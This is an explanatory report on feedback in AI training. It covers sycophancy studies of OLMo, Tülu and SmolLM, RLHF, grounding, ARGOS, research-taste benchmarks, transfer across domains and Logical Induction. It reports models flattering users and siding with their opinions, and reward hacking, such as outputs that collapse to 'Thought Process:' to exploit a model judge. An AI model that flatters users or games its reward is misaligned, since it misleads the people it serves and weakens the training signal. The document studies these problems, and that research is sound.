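| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
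| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy, confirmed that strengthening it could make the model more sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training triggered the pattern about equally in two of the three models. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that triggered the pattern most strongly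 in each model all came from that stage.

This is good evidence that removing preference training wouldn't remove sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the text for supervised fine-tuning was written by other language models that had gone through preference training themselves, and Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers also triggered the sycophantic pattern more than the rejected ones, as we would expect from the theory.

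The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues measured higher rewards for agreement than for correction on a minority of prompts, and the reverse on the rest. Preference training could therefore make a model noticeably worse on some questions while barely changing its average score.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, at different stages of training, for two kinds of sycophancy. The first, giving weight to a claim in the prompt, was already present in every base model. The second, dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training.

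The second finding conflicts with the high base-model scores in the first test. Base models often ramble or invent further questions instead of answering, so the result may depend on how researchers filter their replies. But both papers find sycophancy in models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, so human preferences can't be its only direct source.

### What human approval can teach

RLHF became popular because it makes models much more useful. A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, since the text could continue that way. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on examples and human feedback, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Nobody has an automatic test for most of what users ask for, such as a clear explanation or a tactful letter.

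Approval can also reward honesty and sound argument, if the judges can recognise them. In the reading task, people's judgments were unreliable after three minutes, but the combined verdicts of three to five people with no time limit were good enough to serve as the "correct" answers. Experts' grades also helped train DeepSeekMath-V2 to find real faults in proofs. The main obstacle is cost, since developers can afford careful judgments for only a small share of the answers a model writes in training.

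Language models can help people check more answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues list four methods. A model can split a task into parts that are easier to judge, write test cases, criticise an answer, or debate another model in front of a judge. Debate might help because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. They cite one experiment in which debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers, and another in which two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. They also note that most experiments with assisted judges haven't used the subtle, misleading errors that RLHF might produce.

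### Reasoning and combined training

Preference training has a mixed record on reasoning. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) states that ordinary reward models have improved results on hard reasoning problems only to a limited extent. But training with a reward model built on general preferences raised the accuracy of Chandna and colleagues' model on the reading task from chance to 72%. Approval can therefore teach a model to reason better about a text, at least when the reward model is also given the text.

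Many developers now use both kinds of reward. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then RLVR. The final stage of training for the released version of R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added preference-based rewards to the rule-based ones only in the last 400, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

Adding RLVR after preference training can restore some of the lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that in one version of a model, RLVR made answers more varied in meaning on most tasks, especially programming and summarising, but more uniform in wording. RLVR often reduces coverage in base models. The effect may have differed here because the earlier stages had already removed so much variety.

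RLVR doesn't reliably correct flaws learned from human preferences. The share of opinion questions on which OLMo 3 sided with the user rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by another 11.7 points during RLVR. In Tülu 3, RLVR added only 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the cause of these increases in the data, because RLVR has no fixed set of answers to examine. A check on mathematics or code neither rewards nor penalises a model for agreeing with a user's politics.

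## Grounding where no quick check exists

For many questions, no program can check an answer and no rater can reliably judge one by reading it. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and an economist years to learn whether a forecast was right. A reasoner can still learn about such questions if something outside it eventually shows whether its answers were right. People often call this grounding, though the word also has another meaning.

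### Meaning and correction

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up any symbol, but will find only more symbols. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. For its symbols to mean anything to the computer itself, they must be connected to the things they represent, for example through the senses.

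Grounding can also mean correction by something independent of the system, such as a proof checker or an experiment. Correction and meaning can each exist without the other. Lean's kernel reliably rejects invalid proofs about primes, though nothing in it connects the word "prime" with anything outside the program. Doctors who bled patients to cure fevers knew what blood and fever were, but they lacked a fair comparison between patients who were bled and patients who weren't, and the practice lasted for centuries.

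Reliability therefore depends on correction, which understanding the words doesn't provide. But someone has to know what a check applies to. A thermometer reading can be used to correct a claim about a patient only if someone took it from that patient, and a Lean proof supports a theorem only if someone stated the theorem correctly in Lean. People can connect a check to its subject for a system that can't.

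### Premises that logic cannot supply

A logic checker would accept the argument "Every metal sinks in water; lithium is a metal; therefore lithium sinks in water", but lithium floats. To find the false premise, someone has to weigh a piece of lithium or look up the result.

Everyday arguments also leave premises out. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, built a system called ARGOS for true-or-false questions that the stated premises don't settle. In one example, from a children's reading exercise, a given fact is that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether this happens because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A logic solver alone can't answer because the text has no premise about what white surfaces do with sunlight. ARGOS handles such questions in rounds.

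1. The solver tries to prove the claim or its opposite. If it can't prove either, it lists the simple facts that follow from the premises.
2. A language model answers the question five times. If enough of its answers agree, ARGOS returns the majority answer. All five must agree at first, and the required share falls by 10 percentage points each round.
3. Otherwise, ARGOS picks one or two facts from the solver's list, and the model proposes something that follows from them by common sense, such as "if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun".
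4. The same model rates how plausible and how relevant the new rule is. If both ratings are above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, ARGOS adds the rule to the premises and starts the next round.

In the fox example, two more rules lead from "reflects the sun" to "white does not absorb the sun", and the solver then proves the claim false.

On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, Llama 3 8B scored 81% with ARGOS and 71% with a vote among 20 answers. A method that relied on the solver alone scored 43%. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, ARGOS with a larger Llama model corrected 112 of the wrong answers from voting but made 35 of the right ones wrong.

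The researchers knew all the rules behind the CLUTRR puzzles, so they could check the premises ARGOS added. None of them changed a puzzle's correct answer, so the 35 spoiled answers probably came from the model's votes. Most subjects have no complete list of rules to check against. ARGOS counts a premise as common sense if it "seems true to a large language model without any context". If the model had rated "white surfaces absorb sunlight" as plausible, the solver could have proved the opposite answer with equally valid steps.

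Most of these tests also left out problems that had been badly translated into logic. Including them lowered the FOLIO score by only about two points, but on QUAIL, a set of much messier reading questions, ARGOS's score fell from 82% to 73%.

### What different kinds of feedback can settle

ARGOS uses a sound checker to verify its inferences but relies only on a model to judge its premises. Correcting a premise requires feedback from another source, and the possible sources differ greatly in which questions they can settle.

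| Source | What it settles | Usual delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | What a program does with a given input | Seconds | The tests miss cases, or the task isn't worth learning |
| Measurement | The value of a quantity at one time and place | Minutes to years | Noise, or a quantity that is a poor stand-in for the goal |
| Forecasts that come due | Whether a stated event happened | Days to decades | Luck, vague wording, or many events with one cause |
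| Unlabelled text | What an author wrote next | None | The author was wrong |
| Rubrics scored by a model | Whether a model thinks an answer meets listed criteria | Seconds | Bad criteria, wrong verdicts, or answers that exploit the judge |

Running code gives quick and exact feedback, but only about code, so the benefit of training on it can be narrow. Absolute Zero trains a model on programming tasks that the model writes itself. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Barriers* that the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 30.1 percentage points higher than its starting model on programming and 23.3 points lower in other fields.

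Measurement can settle claims about the world, but the quantity measured may not be the one that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and recordings confirmed that the drugs did so. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

Forecasts test judgment about the future directly. A common way to score them is the squared error. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an average penalty of

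q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true probability, if they know it. But a few results say little. If someone gives 70% to each of ten independent events and six happen, that is ordinary luck. If they do the same for 100 events and 60 happen, the result is more than two standard deviations below the expected 70, which suggests overconfidence. With ten-year forecasts, those 100 results take ten years to arrive, and a single recession could decide many of them at once.

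Unlabelled text gives immediate feedback on almost any subject. RPT, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly. Another method, RLP, has the model write a chain of thought first and rewards it for how much the chain improves the prediction. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next word from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. This check is independent of the model's opinion because the model can't change the text. But it rewards matching the text even when the text is wrong, so reasoning that leads to "bleeding cures fever" would earn the reward on a medical book from 1800.

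A rubric splits a judgment into smaller ones. For medical advice, the criteria might include whether the answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction and whether it says when to see a doctor. Gupta and Joshi point out that both the criteria and the verdicts can be wrong. They also describe a training run against a model judge that accepted some common opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". That judge could compare outputs with known answers, which a judge with only a rubric may not have. But some criteria can be checked independently. For example, a program can look up whether a court case cited in a legal argument exists, although not whether the case supports the argument.

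### The "Era of Experience"

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue for feedback from the world. They argue that learning from human text and ratings is reaching its limits, because it can't take a system far beyond what people already know. When a person rates a plan by reading it, the reward reflects what that person expects to happen, so a plan that is better than it looks gets a low score.

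Silver and Sutton instead want agents that act over long periods and learn from the consequences of their actions. An agent that gives health advice might learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching agent from exam results. Users would help decide which signals the agent learns from. AlphaZero is a precedent, since it surpassed human players without anyone rating its moves.

In chess, however, a system can play as many games as it needs with little effort, and the results are exact. Results from the world come much more slowly. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 10,400 steps, and each step depended on the model produced by the previous one. If every step had to wait a week for its results, training would take 200 years, even with all the attempts within a step running in parallel. A simulator is faster, but its results are only as good as its model of the world.

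Some experiments are also too dangerous to run. An agent can exploit a measured signal just as it can exploit a reward model. For example, exam results rise if a teacher drills pupils on last year's questions. Letting users correct the signals may help, but it brings back the human judgment the proposal was meant to rely on less. For some questions, such as what a law ought to say, people disagree about which consequences count as success.

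These objections limit where the approach works, but they don't refute it. It looks most promising when results arrive within hours and measure the goal itself, as they do in much of AI research.

### Choosing experiments when results come back

When results are slow or expensive to get, choosing experiments well helps more than making many guesses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single AI chip and reports the score, and the model then decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

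Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent progress has been mainly in speed.

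In all these runs, the models had a clean score to aim for. In a further test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid both the score and how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The hidden-score multipliers also understate how well the models compare with people, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores.

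Without a score, both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its own training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real ones poorly.

The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also seldom proposed anything very original. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so these tasks may not call for one.

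Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments, in effect making forecasts that could be checked within hours. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

Models look weaker when they have to judge research without seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where chance would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that human researchers agree with one another on 77%. The researchers' preferences are not experimental results, so a disagreement doesn't prove the model wrong.

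*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a slower way to check research ideas. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the experimenters compared with papers people in the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose similar tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. This comparison measures what researchers chose to pursue, which may not be what was most worth pursuing. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from models also rated the models' proposals lower, especially for their chance of success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably not overlooked opportunities.

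### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Developers could rely much less on slow feedback if training on checkable problems also improved reasoning about everything else. In a forum post about *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues say it is uncertain whether good judgment about checkable research will carry over to research that is hard to check.

The evidence from law and medicine is mostly discouraging. Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. On average, pass@1 rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields that the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in others. Because the models had trained on different data in different ways, the researchers also ran a more controlled experiment with three copies of one small model, training each on 40,000 problems from a single area.

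Training on mathematics improved reasoning about code, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved reasoning about law, finance or medicine. Training on questions that need knowledge of subjects like these improved mathematics and code, but training on one such subject didn't reliably improve another. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a model that doesn't know the relevant law or drug can't make up for that by reasoning better.

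Results conflict on whether training in one field improves performance in others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9.1% to between 21% and 24% but made the models worse at coding. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), similar training left code and science performance almost unchanged and made the largest models worse at logic puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model improved somewhat at science after training in other fields, but barely improved at logic or puzzles. Mathematical gains carried over to other fields in only some of the more than 20 models tested for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025).

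In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such conflicts. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

They suggest that training mainly changes which strategy a model chooses. Let S be the strategies that training favours for a new problem, and M the strategies that work on it. In their simplified theory, the probability that the trained model picks a strategy that works is

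π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S),

where π₀ is the probability before training, and S ∩ M contains the strategies that are in both groups. The model drops every strategy outside S and keeps the relative odds of those inside it.

For example, suppose that training leaves a model choosing only between formal deduction and going through cases, in their original proportions, while a legal question calls for going through cases or comparing precedents. One model starts with probabilities of 30% for deduction, 20% for cases and 50% for precedents. Training lowers its chance of choosing a strategy that works from 70% to 20/50, or 40%. A second model starts with 10% for deduction, 30% for cases, 20% for precedents and 40% for other strategies that don't work. The same training raises its chance from 50% to 30/40, or 75%.

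The Qwen model's solutions fit this account fairly well. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that training created those strategies.

A model's score can also rise after training because it formats its answers differently. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. After the model imitated worked solutions, its score on MATH-500, which was not used in training, rose from 13% to 55%, partly because it had started to format its answers as the test required. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%. This second gain is better evidence of transfer, though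 only from one part of mathematics to another.

Training on the steps of an argument may carry over better than training on answers, as the small experiment with LogicGuide suggested.

Philosophy is even harder to assess. None of Hu, Zhu and colleagues' 16 benchmarks covers it, and philosophers often disagree about the right answer. The tests in law and medicine use questions with agreed answers, so a good score on them is only indirect evidence that a model can write a sound argument about what the law ought to be.

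### What slow feedback can do in principle

A reasoner that gets its answers late can still judge new questions well if the old answers reveal a pattern. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved this for mathematical statements in *Logical Induction*. In their set-up, a theorem prover works slowly through all possible proofs, and a reasoner has to give sensible probabilities to statements the prover hasn't reached.

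"Logical Induction" treats these probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. Each must compute its trades for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A "logical inductor" is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

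Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. Each day it does the following.

1. It adds another trader from an endless list that includes every possible efficient trader.
2. It gives each trader a limited budget and combines all their trades into one, with less weight on traders further down the list.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trade can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

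If any single trader could exploit the market, the combination could too. The prices prevent that, so no trader can.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and each run takes much longer than the last. The prover can confirm the claim for the hundredth input only by running the program, which could take thousands of years. If the market kept pricing such claims at 60 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 and buy another. The trader would make 40 cents each time and never risk more than 60. No trader can do this forever, so the price of the nth claim on day n must approach $1.

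The general theorem is that if an efficient program can list the provable statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the probability assigned to φₙ on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

In the limit, the prices also form a consistent set of probabilities, in which provable statements get 1, disprovable statements get 0, and all others fall in between. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the claim that a particular one of them is 7 gets a probability of about 10% until the prover proves or disproves it.

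All of this depends on the prover being right. If it accepted a false axiom, the prices of false statements that follow from that axiom would also approach $1.

The theorem also sets no limit on how long the market takes to price statements correctly. The market may misprice any number of them before it learns a pattern, and a trader who spots the mistake may wait a very long time to be paid. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any threshold below 100%, such as 99%, no computer program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its probability will stay above that threshold.

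To see why, suppose such a program existed. Someone could then find out whether any statement has a proof by searching for one while watching the statement's price. The search would find a proof if there were one. Otherwise, the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss one of the deadlines that every provable statement must meet, which would show that there is no proof. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

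The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose which questions to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".
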